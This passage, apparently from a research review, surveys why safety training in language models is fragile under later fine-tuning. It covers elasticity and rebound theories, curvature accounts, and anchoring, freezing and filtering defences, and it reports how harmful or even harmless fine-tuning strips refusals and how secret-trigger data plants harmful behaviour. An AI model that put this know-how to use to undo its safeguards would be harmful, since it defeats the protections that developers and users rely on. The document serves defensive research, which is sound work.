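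They found several kinds of evidence for wrappers. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count "a" and damaged the new ability. A linear probe could still read the number of "a"s from the network's internal signals. Further training on the original task also restored the old behaviour quickly. This took between 100 and 1,000 steps, compared with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, if pretraining had given the model enough practice at counting "b". Otherwise, it took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had never specialised in "a".

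Jain and colleagues then repeated the test with small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. Two of the fine-tuned models are the fairest to compare with the control, because all three started out writing twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the two fine-tuned models had reached 56% and 44%, and the control 31%. After 300 steps, they were at 69% and 81%, and the control at 44%.

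This is good evidence that the ability had survived, but the exact figures are rough. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on as few as 16 stories. If so, the gap between 44% and 31% is two stories. The control also caught up by 3,000 steps. A model can sometimes learn a new ability with little training, so a fast return does not by itself prove that the ability had survived.

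Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining. At the higher of these rates, the probes sometimes recovered less of the old ability, and in one hand-built model, fine-tuning changed the underlying computation instead of adding to it. This happened only when the training data offered no shortcut, such as adding 1. Whether a larger change alters the old mechanism therefore depends partly on the data.

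### The elasticity theory

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains the fragility by the relative sizes of the datasets. It calls a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour "elasticity" and derives it from the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text the probability p, an ideal code can store it in about −log₂ p bits, so learning to predict a dataset is the same as learning to compress it. A model of limited size that has to compress several datasets does best by favouring the largest.

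A small example shows how this makes alignment fragile. Suppose the pretraining data contain 1,000,000 answers to some kind of request, 80% of which comply and 20% refuse, and the alignment data contain 1,000 answers, all refusals. The single refusal probability that best fits all the data is 20.080%. Adding 100 compliant answers lowers it to 20.078%. Each alignment answer then takes about 0.00014 more bits to store, while the average pretraining answer changes by only about 0.00000014 bits, because the combined probabilities already fit the pretraining data almost perfectly. The effect per answer is about a thousand times larger for the alignment data, which contain a thousandth as many answers as the pretraining data.

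Ji and colleagues prove a general version of this inverse relation. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, the change in its fit to each older dataset is inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

size of dataset × change in KL divergence from it ≈ constant.

They compare this with Hooke's law for springs joined end to end. The same force acts on every spring, so the stiffer ones stretch less. The pretraining dataset corresponds to the stiff spring, and the alignment dataset, which is often many thousands of times smaller, corresponds to the loose one.

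The theory ignores the order of training and treats the model as if it had fitted all its data at once. In the example above, the model would then refuse only a fifth of the time, but real alignment training comes last and can make a model refuse almost always. The proof also assumes that each dataset follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few outcomes have much of the total probability. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the theory's main limitation.

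#### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues test two predictions. One, resistance, is that a pretrained model is harder to move away from its original behaviour than to move back. To measure it, they saved three successive checkpoints from a supervised fine-tuning run and collected answers from each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers, and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers. The table gives the training loss for the first and third checkpoints.

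| Model | General instructions, forward | General instructions, back | Safety data, forward | Safety data, back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.2346 | 0.1666 | 0.2883 | 0.2845 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.2345 | 0.1835 | 0.2606 | 0.2464 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.2589 | 0.2341 | 0.2709 | 0.2277 |

Training back toward an earlier checkpoint gave a lower loss than training forward in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). But the two directions use different target answers, and training loss depends on how predictable those answers are as well as on how far the model has to move. If the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text, the loss would be lower for any model trained on it.

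The more surprising prediction, called rebound, is that the more thoroughly developers align a model, the faster it reverts under opposite training. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive data began with better scores but ended with worse ones after the opposite training. Scores fell steeply at first and then levelled off. The early fall was steeper in larger models when they compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It was also steeper with more pretraining in versions of TinyLlama trained on 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

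Under the inverse relation, a model aligned on 10,000 examples should lose about a tenth as much of its fit to them as a model aligned on 1,000, so more alignment data should make alignment last longer. The rebound experiments showed the opposite. The theory may still be right that pretraining dominates, but it does not explain this result.

The effect of model size is also uncertain. Sabbaghi and colleagues gave safety training to Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. The larger models lost less safety for a given amount of drift. This does not directly contradict the results of Ji and colleagues, because the two studies used different training methods and different kinds of later data, but rebound may not keep growing with model size. Ji and colleagues tested no model above 13 billion parameters, and they did not track elasticity through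 a full course of pretraining and alignment because of the cost.

### Sharp directions and narrow refusals

Springer and colleagues look for the cause in the geometry of the weights. For a small weight change Δ, the loss of a trained behaviour is approximately

½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each direction of change affects the model's outputs on that behaviour. They find that a few directions account for most of F. This ought to be reassuring. If 10 directions out of a billion matter, a random update puts on average only one part in 100 million of its squared length into them, so training on an unrelated task should almost never damage safety.

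Their answer is that training follows a curved path. For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both starting at zero, and safety depends only on y, falling by ½λy² as y moves away from zero. The new task's loss is −x − cxy. At the start, the gradient points along x only, so the training looks safe. But as x grows, changing y begins to help with the task too. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2, so the loss of safety is about λc²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16, so safety would appear to collapse suddenly after barely changing at first.

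Springer and colleagues prove a general form of this fourth-power law for cases where the new task's curvature pushes the weights towards the sensitive directions. They simplify the proof by assuming a perfectly aligned starting model, but report that the main results also hold under weaker conditions. The approximation behind the law has an error that can grow with the cube of the total weight change. Early in training, a cubic term is larger than a fourth-power one, so the stated bounds do not guarantee the law unless that error is small.

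Springer and colleagues tested other parts of the theory and found that F did have a few dominant directions. After full fine-tuning, the overlap between those directions and the weight change separated the harmful datasets from the harmless ones, with one exception. With LoRA, the overlap did not clearly predict harm. They suspect that intruder dimensions make the original model's sensitive directions a poor guide.

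Guo and colleagues measured the same kind of curvature but reached a different conclusion. In their Llama model, safety training made the curvature for refusals about 100 times smaller in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it rose by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer, compared with 1.2 for the science questions. They conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests but that fine-tuning disrupts the final step from recognition to refusal.

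A simpler reading of these measurements is that the loss of refusals may have caused the rise in curvature, rather than the reverse. Guo and colleagues calculated curvature from the gradients on refusals in the safety training data. Those gradients shrink when the model gives the refusals high probability and grow when it stops doing so. They also copied the safe model's internal state after the last layer into the damaged model, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. But almost nothing happens after the last layer except the conversion to token scores, so copying that state would restore most of the preference wherever the damage was in the network.

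Better evidence for their conclusion is that the damaged Llama models could still refuse when given the opening of an apology. Without any retraining, this cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model that had received 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one that had received 256. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes the idea of separate safety directions. It describes safety as entangled with other behaviour in the weights, and finds the same pattern in a small Llama model aligned with DPO.

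*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* works with probabilities instead of weights. It splits the effect of each step of supervised fine-tuning into a driving force, which depends on the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current answers. In the simplest case, the rebound force on the next token is

−S × C₊ + (1 − S) × C₋,

where S is the probability of an aligned answer. C₊ is the sum of the squared next-token probabilities among aligned answers, and C₋ is the same sum among the others. Both are high when a few tokens dominate.

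Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.9, and its compliant answers are spread evenly over ten openings, so that C₋ is 0.1. The force is −0.89 if every refusal opens with the same word (C₊ = 1), but only −0.08 if the refusals are also spread evenly over ten openings (C₊ = 0.1). The two forces cancel exactly when the new training answers match the model's own, so the formula does not mean that a model reverts by itself.

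The experiments fit this account. Models trained on less varied refusals lost safety faster during later fine-tuning than models that had been equally safe before it, even when the later data were harmless. Misaligned behaviour was just as easy to reverse as aligned behaviour. But the paper did not measure the forces directly, and its theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) considers another possible factor, the similarity between the safety data and the later training data. These accounts point to the amount of data, the sharpness of certain directions, the variety of refusals or this similarity, and none treats the distance between the aligned and pretrained models as the cause. Models that had moved equally far from their pretrained versions could still differ in any of these factors.

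### The argument against minimal change

The case for blaming minimal change can be put in four premises:

1. Anchored training moves the model only a little.
2. A model that has moved only a little keeps its old behaviour intact underneath.
3. Behaviour that is still intact returns after very little training.
4. Moving the model further would make its alignment last.

Training with a KL penalty that anchors the model to a reference model usually changes the weights only a little, but the penalty may not be the reason. Mukherjee and colleagues found that nearly the same share of weights stayed unchanged with and without it. A small average divergence per token can also add up to a large change in outputs. Sabbaghi and colleagues tuned their penalty to keep the divergence near 0.1 nats per token, which comes to 20 nats over a 200-token answer. That is enough for the trained model to always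 give an answer that the reference model would give once in 485 million attempts.

The experiments with wrappers support the view that the old behaviour stays intact after training, as do the DPO studies in which the neurons that promote toxic words survived. Both used small models. A small weight change does not guarantee that the old mechanism stays intact, and a large change may also leave it alone.

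The idea that intact behaviour returns with little training has the best support. The story-writing models regained plot twists faster than a model learning them for the first time. The effect also holds in the opposite direction, since damaged models regain their refusals very quickly. But fine-tuning on compliant answers also produces the largest updates when the model almost always refuses, whatever training made it refuse.

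The case for blaming small changes depends mostly on whether larger changes would last longer, and the evidence on that is mixed. The rebound experiments suggest they would not, since safety fell faster and further in models trained on more safe data. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, however, found that models returned to their baseline about equally fast regardless of how long the first training lasted. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, models trained on 10,000 safety examples held up better than models trained on 256, clearly in Llama and slightly in Qwen.

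The amount of safety data is a poor measure of how far training moves a model, because a model can be trained on many examples and hardly change if it already fits them. None of these comparisons reports how far the models had moved from their pretrained versions. Rebound is therefore a reason not to simply add more safety data of the same kind, but it doesn't show that a larger change in the model would fail.

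Training with little or no KL penalty has not made behaviour durable either. Guo and colleagues' extra safety training was ordinary SFT with no KL penalty, and 100 harmless examples undid most of it. Their DPO model, whose loss did include a reference model, fared about the same. In the mathematics run that ended below its starting score, the KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, too small to hold the model near its reference. These models may still have moved little for other reasons, such as low learning rates or, in the mathematics run, the use of LoRA. So the results show that removing the penalty is not enough to make behaviour durable, but they do not show that the distance a model moves in training is irrelevant.

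Training that reaches deeper into the answer can also be fragile. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), harmless fine-tuning quickly undid the safety of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model trained to recover from harmful openings. A separate safeguard that acts on the model's internal safety signals still produced refusals in over 99% of cases after 1,000 steps of the same fine-tuning, so the model still had the information it needed to refuse but no longer used it.

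### A direct test of the anchor

Sabbaghi and colleagues come closest to testing whether the anchor causes fragility. Their reinforcement learning method, FRPO, looks for policies whose reward would stay high after any later change within a set KL distance. In one experiment, they gave models safety training with different values of beta, which sets the strength of the anchor, and then fine-tuned them on other data. The models trained with a smaller beta had moved further from the reference, and they kept more of their safety reward.

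This is the best evidence that a weaker KL constraint can make alignment last longer, but it is narrow. The experiments varied beta only with FRPO, which uses the extra freedom to search for policies that survive later fine-tuning. Ordinary RLHF does not optimise for this, so the same freedom might have other effects, such as letting the model exploit errors in the reward model. The experiments also covered only KL values that did not harm the model's helpfulness or the variety of its answers, so the result does not extend to much larger changes.

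Their main experiments suggest that how well safety survives later fine-tuning can depend on where a model ends up, as well as how far it has moved from the reference. They adjusted beta so that models trained with FRPO and with ordinary GRPO ended at about the same KL divergence from the reference. The two kinds of model were about equally safe at first and learned the later task about equally well, but the FRPO models kept more of their safety.

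No published study seems to have run this test on ordinary RLHF or DPO with several anchor strengths, models matched for refusal rate, and the same later training for each. The claim that anchoring causes fragility is therefore still a reasonable hypothesis supported by one limited experiment. The fragility itself is much better established, and it appears both with and without an anchor.

### When reversibility is useful

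Because trained behaviour is easy to reverse, developers can also repair a model with little data. Guo and colleagues found that after training on 100 harmless examples had raised the rate of harmful answers, 10 safety examples brought it back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. General ability mostly stayed the same, though fully fine-tuned models that had originally received 10,000 safety examples lost 11 to 13 points on a reading test. The rate of harmful answers also doesn't measure excessive refusals, so a model that refused every request would score 0% too.

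Later fine-tuning can also easily undo behaviour that developers never wanted. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* reports that a few steps of training on good answers removed most of the broad misbehaviour that models had picked up from narrow bad data. A few steps of bad training could bring the misbehaviour back, so the repair was incomplete.

Easy correction matters because developers make mistakes. A safety dataset might teach a model to refuse ordinary medical questions, or a reward model might teach it to flatter users. If this behaviour were as durable as developers want good behaviour to be, fixing it could require a long retraining run or a return to an earlier checkpoint. Methods that make behaviour hard to change also preserve behaviour that only seemed right when it was trained.

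The danger depends on who can train the weights. If only the developer can, reversibility is mostly an advantage, and the main risk is that a later training stage accidentally weakens safety and nobody tests for it. If customers can fine-tune the model through an interface, they may weaken its safeguards without meaning to, but the developer can test the result and add safety examples before releasing it. Once the weights are public, anyone can reverse the training, and the developer can't repair the copies. Ji and colleagues warn that cheaper methods of reversal would shift the balance between attackers and defenders for open models. Stolen weights carry the same risk, so a developer who relies on reversibility to correct a model also has to keep its weights secure.

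## Anchoring to an aligned model to protect its behaviour in later training

A KL penalty keeps a model's behaviour close to that of a reference model, whether that behaviour is good or bad. If the reference is the pretrained model, the penalty preserves its tendency to answer harmful requests along with its knowledge. Fine-tuning an aligned model can make it less safe, even when the training data is harmless. Developers can limit this loss by using the aligned model itself as the reference, so that the penalty protects its refusals.

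In the refusal example, the pretrained model refuses with probability 0.2 and the aligned model with probability 0.9. Suppose a developer trains the aligned model further using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The table shows the optimal probability of refusing under each reference model, first when the new reward doesn't depend on whether the model refuses, and then when it is one point higher for compliant answers than for refusals.

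| New reward | Beta | Pretrained model as reference | Aligned model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores refusals | Any | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Favours compliance | 2 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Favours compliance | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Favours compliance | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.0004 |

In every row, the odds of refusing are 36 times higher with the aligned reference than with the pretrained one. The first row shows that anchoring to the pretrained model would undo the safety training even if nothing in the new reward favoured compliance. The last row shows that a weak anchor to the aligned model helps little when the reward favours compliance.

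In supervised fine-tuning, developers can add a forward KL penalty with weight λ to the loss. If they compute it on the same prompts as the task, the best policy for each prompt is a weighted average of the training answers and the reference's answers:

π(y) = (p_data(y) + λ × p_ref(y)) / (1 + λ).

If every training answer complies and λ is 1, a model anchored to the aligned reference refuses with probability 0.45. But if the training answers teach a new skill that the reference lacks, the model uses that skill only half the time. A uniform penalty penalizes a lost refusal and a newly learned skill equally, so most of the methods below are designed to limit what the anchor applies to.

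### Restraining the first few tokens

Since safety training mostly changes how an answer begins, Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning loss that restrains mainly the first five tokens:

−Σ (2/β_t) × ln σ( β_t × ln( π(y_t)/π_aligned(y_t) ) ),

where the sum runs over the tokens y_t of the training answer, and each probability depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The constant β_t sets the restraint at position t. They used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 after that.

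The gradient for each token is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by

2 / (1 + ρ^β_t), where ρ = π(y_t)/π_aligned(y_t).

At the start of training, ρ and the multiplier are both 1, so the model learns at the usual rate. Once a token is ten times as likely as under the aligned model, the multiplier is 0.02 if it is the second token in the answer and 0.89 if it is the twentieth. The multiplier never reaches zero or turns negative, so the loss slows the change but does not pull the model back toward the aligned one.

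They compared this loss with ordinary SFT on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful answers to at most 1.7% of the test requests beforehand.

| Later training data | Harmful answers, SFT (%) | Harmful answers, restrained (%) | Task score, SFT | Task score, restrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | – | – |
| Examples of absolute obedience | 79.5 | 8.1 | – | – |
| Harmful answers tied to a secret trigger | 90.9 | 10.9 | – | – |
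| Conversation summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The restraint cost Llama about four points in mathematics, but it cost a Gemma model of similar size nothing.

### Restraining safety-related words

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, select vocabulary tokens instead of positions. Their method, PACT, first has an aligned model answer harmful requests. At each position, it takes the probability the aligned model gives each token in the vocabulary and subtracts the probability the pretrained model gives it. It then averages the differences for each token and keeps the 50 tokens with the largest averages. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and a comma.

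Raising the scores of these 50 safety tokens in Qwen2.5-7B cut successful attacks from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the safety tokens increased successful attacks only to 41.5%. The tokens are therefore enough to produce refusals, but the model can often refuse without them.

During fine-tuning, PACT adds λ × KL(q_ref‖q) to the usual loss, with λ set to 3. Here q is the trained model's distribution over the 50 tokens, and

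q_ref(v) = p_ref(v) × d(v) / Σ p_ref(u) × d(u),

where d(v) is the average difference for token v and the sum runs over the 50 tokens. Because of the weights d(v), the aligned model does not itself minimise this penalty. The loss pushes towards the most heavily weighted safety tokens, which may help explain why some models ended up safer than they began.

When a training example contains a harmful answer, the reference model predicts each token after reading the harmful words before it. A shallowly aligned model tends to continue such an answer, so anchoring to it there preserves the wrong behaviour. PACT therefore mixes in the reference's predictions when it sees the answer so far but not the user's request, which Wang and colleagues describe as less affected by harmful text. The predictions made without the request get between 27% and 73% of the weight early in the answer and less later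 on.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones. Two of the baselines constrain fine-tuning using the difference between aligned and unaligned weights. Safe LoRA projects the finished weight update onto this difference, and AsFT penalises departures from it during training.

| Method | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Harmful answers after mathematics (%) | News-sorting accuracy (%) | Harmful answers after news sorting (%) |
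|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.6 | 7.0 | 83.2 | 7.0 |
| SFT | 81.7 | 94.5 | 89.9 | 95.0 |
| First-token restraint | 56.0 | 80.0 | 89.3 | 45.5 |
| Safe LoRA | 73.7 | 44.5 | 91.1 | 95.0 |
| AsFT | 80.5 | 48.0 | 89.1 | 70.5 |
| PACT | 80.9 | 29.5 | 89.1 | 13.5 |

PACT has the best overall trade-off here, though its own designers ran the comparison. The choice of tokens explains less of its success than the paper's title suggests. On the news task, a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary left 73.0% of answers harmful. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered this to 69.0%, adding the weights lowered it to 51.5%, and adding the second view of the reference lowered it to 10.5%. Most of the gain came from correcting the reference. When the news data contained no harmful examples, ordinary SFT left safety almost unchanged, and PACT reduced accuracy by 2.3 points for very little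 benefit.

### Choosing the prompts for the penalty

Developers can also choose the prompts on which they compute KL. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, computed it on the task data itself, with a λ of 0.1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly bad answers, about code, law, medicine and security. The penalty reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 90% to 92%. It also reduced the narrow behaviour in the training data by 31% to 62%, although they wanted a defence that would still let customers teach a model unusual behaviour.

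On harmless tasks, the penalty interfered more with learning when the new answers were further from the old ones. It did not hurt learning to answer questions in Faroese, and it lowered accuracy after reinforcement learning in mathematics by three points. But on algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped, the anchored model scored at most 1%, compared with 30% to 38% for ordinary fine-tuning.

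A penalty on separate alignment data avoids this direct conflict. In principle, a flexible enough model could learn the new answers on task prompts and keep the old ones elsewhere. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared this approach with six others in *Selective Generalization* (2025). They tried to train Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice without making it misaligned on other subjects, using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers as alignment data.

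Mixing the alignment examples into the training data helped only when they were given more weight, and the model then learned the medical task less well. The KL penalty and DPO on paired good and bad answers gave the best trade-offs, ahead of methods such as gradient projection and Safe LoRA, but stronger protection still came with weaker task learning.

Their other experiment gave a less clear result. They trained a small Gemma model on greatest common divisors, using conversations in which the users' proposed answers were always correct. The model got better at mathematics but also began to confirm users' false claims. The alignment data showed an assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities. KL did fairly well, but gradient projection had the best trade-off. Results varied a lot across six training runs.

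The choice of alignment data mattered in both experiments. Only alignment data about common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that subject; corrections about capital cities did not. In the medical experiment, a larger and more varied safety dataset worked better than the original 300 examples.

Kaczér and colleagues selected such data by finding harmless examples that several deliberately misaligned models predicted much less well than the aligned model did. They then removed refusals, which had made the trained model's answers less coherent. Adding 5% of these examples to the training data cut broad misalignment by 94% on average and left the narrow behaviour intact. It also caused no problems with the swapped operators. This result is compatible with the finding that KL works better than mixing, because the two teams computed KL on different data and mixed in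 different examples. Both results suggest that the anchor should cover prompts where aligned and misaligned models behave differently.

### Freezing or projecting weights

Developers can also keep the weights that matter most for safety fixed, instead of anchoring the model's outputs. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, scored each neuron and input channel on safety prompts and again on general tasks. They calculated each score by multiplying how much the unit's activity varied across the prompts by the squared size of its outgoing weights. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, about 1.3% of units mattered mainly for safety. Removing them raised the rate of successful attacks from 10% to 66% and lowered general accuracy by only 1.4 points.

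They then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, with these units frozen. They also froze some or all of the "complex" units, which serve both safety and general ability. The table gives the percentage of highly harmful answers.

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safety units and 6% complex units frozen | Safety units and all complex units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
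| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 18.7 |

The partly frozen models reached the same or a lower training loss, but only with twice as many passes through the data. About 70% of the units in Llama-2 are complex, so the strongest version freezes most of the network. Li and Kim argue that the benefit does not come simply from changing less, because LoRA lost more safety than full fine-tuning did. The benefit was much smaller in Llama-3, where they froze these units only in the first 12 blocks, so the method may not carry over well to other models.

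Developers can also use the gradient projection described earlier to protect the directions that matter for safety instead of those that matter for general ability. All the weights stay trainable.

The method needs directions that affect safety and little else. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* tested this by fine-tuning aligned models on mathematics mixed with 20% harmful data, then removing the part of the update that lay in the main directions of alignment training. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Removing these directions hurt mathematical ability more than removing random directions did, with no clear extra gain in safety.

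A further problem is that the training path curves, according to Springer and colleagues, so directions computed once before training may not protect the model for long.

### A penalty that fades during training

An anchor can also keep a model from picking up traits that nobody intended to teach it. In subliminal learning, a student model trained on a teacher's outputs acquires the teacher's traits even when the outputs seem unrelated to them. For example, a student may come to prefer the teacher's favourite animal after training on number sequences the teacher generated. Filtering the data for mentions of the trait does not prevent this.

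Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, propose "liminal training", which penalises forward KL from the student's own starting model. The weight of the penalty stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero:

λ(t) = 1 for t ≤ 1/3, and λ(t) = 1.5 × (1 − t) afterwards,

where t runs from 0 to 1 over the whole of training.

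They tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematical solutions written by teacher models told to love a particular animal. With ordinary fine-tuning, the trained models' probability of naming that animal rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. With liminal training it rose by 0.9 points, and mathematics accuracy improved almost as much on average (22.2 points against 23.0). The loss was larger for Llama-3-8B, which gained 7.3 points less in mathematics than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

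Another experiment used a teacher that solved the problems in French and a 1.5-billion-parameter student that answered questions asked in English. The French figures below are averages over the whole training run.

| KL penalty | Answers in French (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.5 | 29.3 |
| None | 74.6 | 59.1 |
| First pass only | 7.3 | 56.4 |
| Fading (liminal training) | 5.5 | 51.8 |
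| Constant | 4.3 | 38.2 |
| Last pass only | 39.1 | 42.0 |

Averaging over the whole run disadvantages late penalties, because the average includes answers given before the penalty began. But the late penalty also left the student much worse at mathematics than the early penalty did, so the case for anchoring early is still fairly good.

Once the penalty has faded to zero, the loss has the same optimum as ordinary fine-tuning. The protection must therefore come from the path training takes, and longer training without the penalty might gradually remove it. Yanagisawa and colleagues do not identify the mechanism. They also tried to transmit misalignment this way but could not do so reliably, so their results concern preferences and style, not safety.

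### What happens over many updates

Companies often fine-tune a model repeatedly, and small losses of safety can add up. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in turn. Their method uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in the LoRA weights that most affect safety, then removes most of the component of each task gradient that lies along those directions. It also adds a forward KL penalty on the safety examples. After each subject, it tests the model and gives it extra safety training if its refusal rate has fallen by more than 5%.

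The table shows a combined score for refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias. The score began at 91.4. SafeGrad is an earlier method that removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with safety.

| Method | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
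| SafeGrad | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor greatly slowed the loss of safety but did not stop it. If the safety score kept falling by about two points per update, it would reach roughly 52 after twenty updates. The average task score was slightly lower than ordinary LoRA's after three subjects (61.4 against 62.7) and slightly higher after five.

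Most of the protection came from projection. After training on three subjects, adding the KL penalty raised the safety score by only 1.3 points, while recomputing the safety directions after each subject raised it by 5.1. This fits the theory that fixed directions become outdated, but the method's success is harder to reconcile with the evidence that safety has no separate directions.

The KL penalty in SafeAnchor uses the model from the previous update as its reference, so each new reference carries over all the safety loss from earlier updates. Keeping the original aligned model as the reference would avoid this, but could also penalise useful changes made in those updates.

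A fixed reference is not enough either. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on four harmless tasks in a row. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks, averaged over the stages. EWC penalises changes to important weights, and O-LoRA keeps each new adapter at right angles to earlier ones.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
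|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| KL penalty towards the aligned model | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Selection by gradient size | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

The KL penalty barely helped. This is easy to explain if it was applied only to the task prompts, because an aligned model and an unsafe one can give the same answers to harmless questions. In the emergent misalignment experiments, however, the training data contained the bad behaviour, so a penalty on those data directly discouraged it.

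The most successful method used no explicit anchor. It trained only on examples with gradients of about the median size, leaving out those that would change the model most, which were often questions with very short answers. On average, it performed tasks at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning, but it took 51% more computation. The rankings are not settled, since O-LoRA did well in this comparison but poorly in the experiments by Azarbal and colleagues and by Guo, Wu and Yiu.

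### Who can use an anchor

All these methods depend on a trainer who wants to keep the old behaviour. A company that fine-tunes models for customers is in a good position to use these methods, because customers supply the data but the company controls the loss. It has to accept poor results on some unusual tasks or find out which customers need a weaker anchor.

The trainer also needs a sound reference model, because anchoring closely to it will tend to preserve its faults, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. Testing the fine-tuned model only for differences from the reference would miss these faults.

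Someone who has the weights can leave out the penalty, unfreeze the frozen units or choose an unsafe model as the reference. Even brief training without the penalty may undo the protection. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained with a KL penalty became broadly misaligned after a little further training without it.

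## Changing the model more, or earlier, to make behaviour last

Other people can train a published model without an anchor, so lasting protection has to be in the weights. Researchers have tried to put it there by shaping behaviour during pretraining, by hardening a finished model against further training, and by suppressing an ability and then rebuilding the network without it.

### Preferences built into pretraining

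Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, pretraining small models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. In their most successful method, conditional training, a classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence, each after its own marker. When using the model, the researchers prompted it with the "good" marker.

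This lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and hardly affected its results on standard language tests. Models that switched from ordinary pretraining to marked text for only the last half or the last tenth of pretraining remained more toxic. In a similar experiment on leaking personal details, an automated search for hostile prompts needed ten rounds to make the conditionally trained model leak as much as a fine-tuned model did after one.

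The model trained on marked text from the start also received two to ten times as much of it, so the advantage may come from the amount of feedback as well as the timing. Korbak and colleagues did not test whether later fine-tuning on toxic text would reverse the effect. Conditional training does not keep a model from learning to write toxic text, because it trains the model to do so after every "bad" marker.

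### Knowledge the model never learned

Filtering removes unwanted text before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents related to biological threats and pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their filter searched for keywords, then passed documents containing several of them to a small classifier. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document flagged by the keyword search, about 8% of the pretraining set. The filtered models scored much lower on harmless stand-in questions about the target subject and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests.

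O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on papers about the missing subject. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by post-training methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge, though it quickly broke the post-training safeguard they used for comparison.

They concede that 10,000 steps, which used about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining, is not a large amount of training. Finding good data may be a bigger obstacle, since the research dataset they used and its test questions together cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

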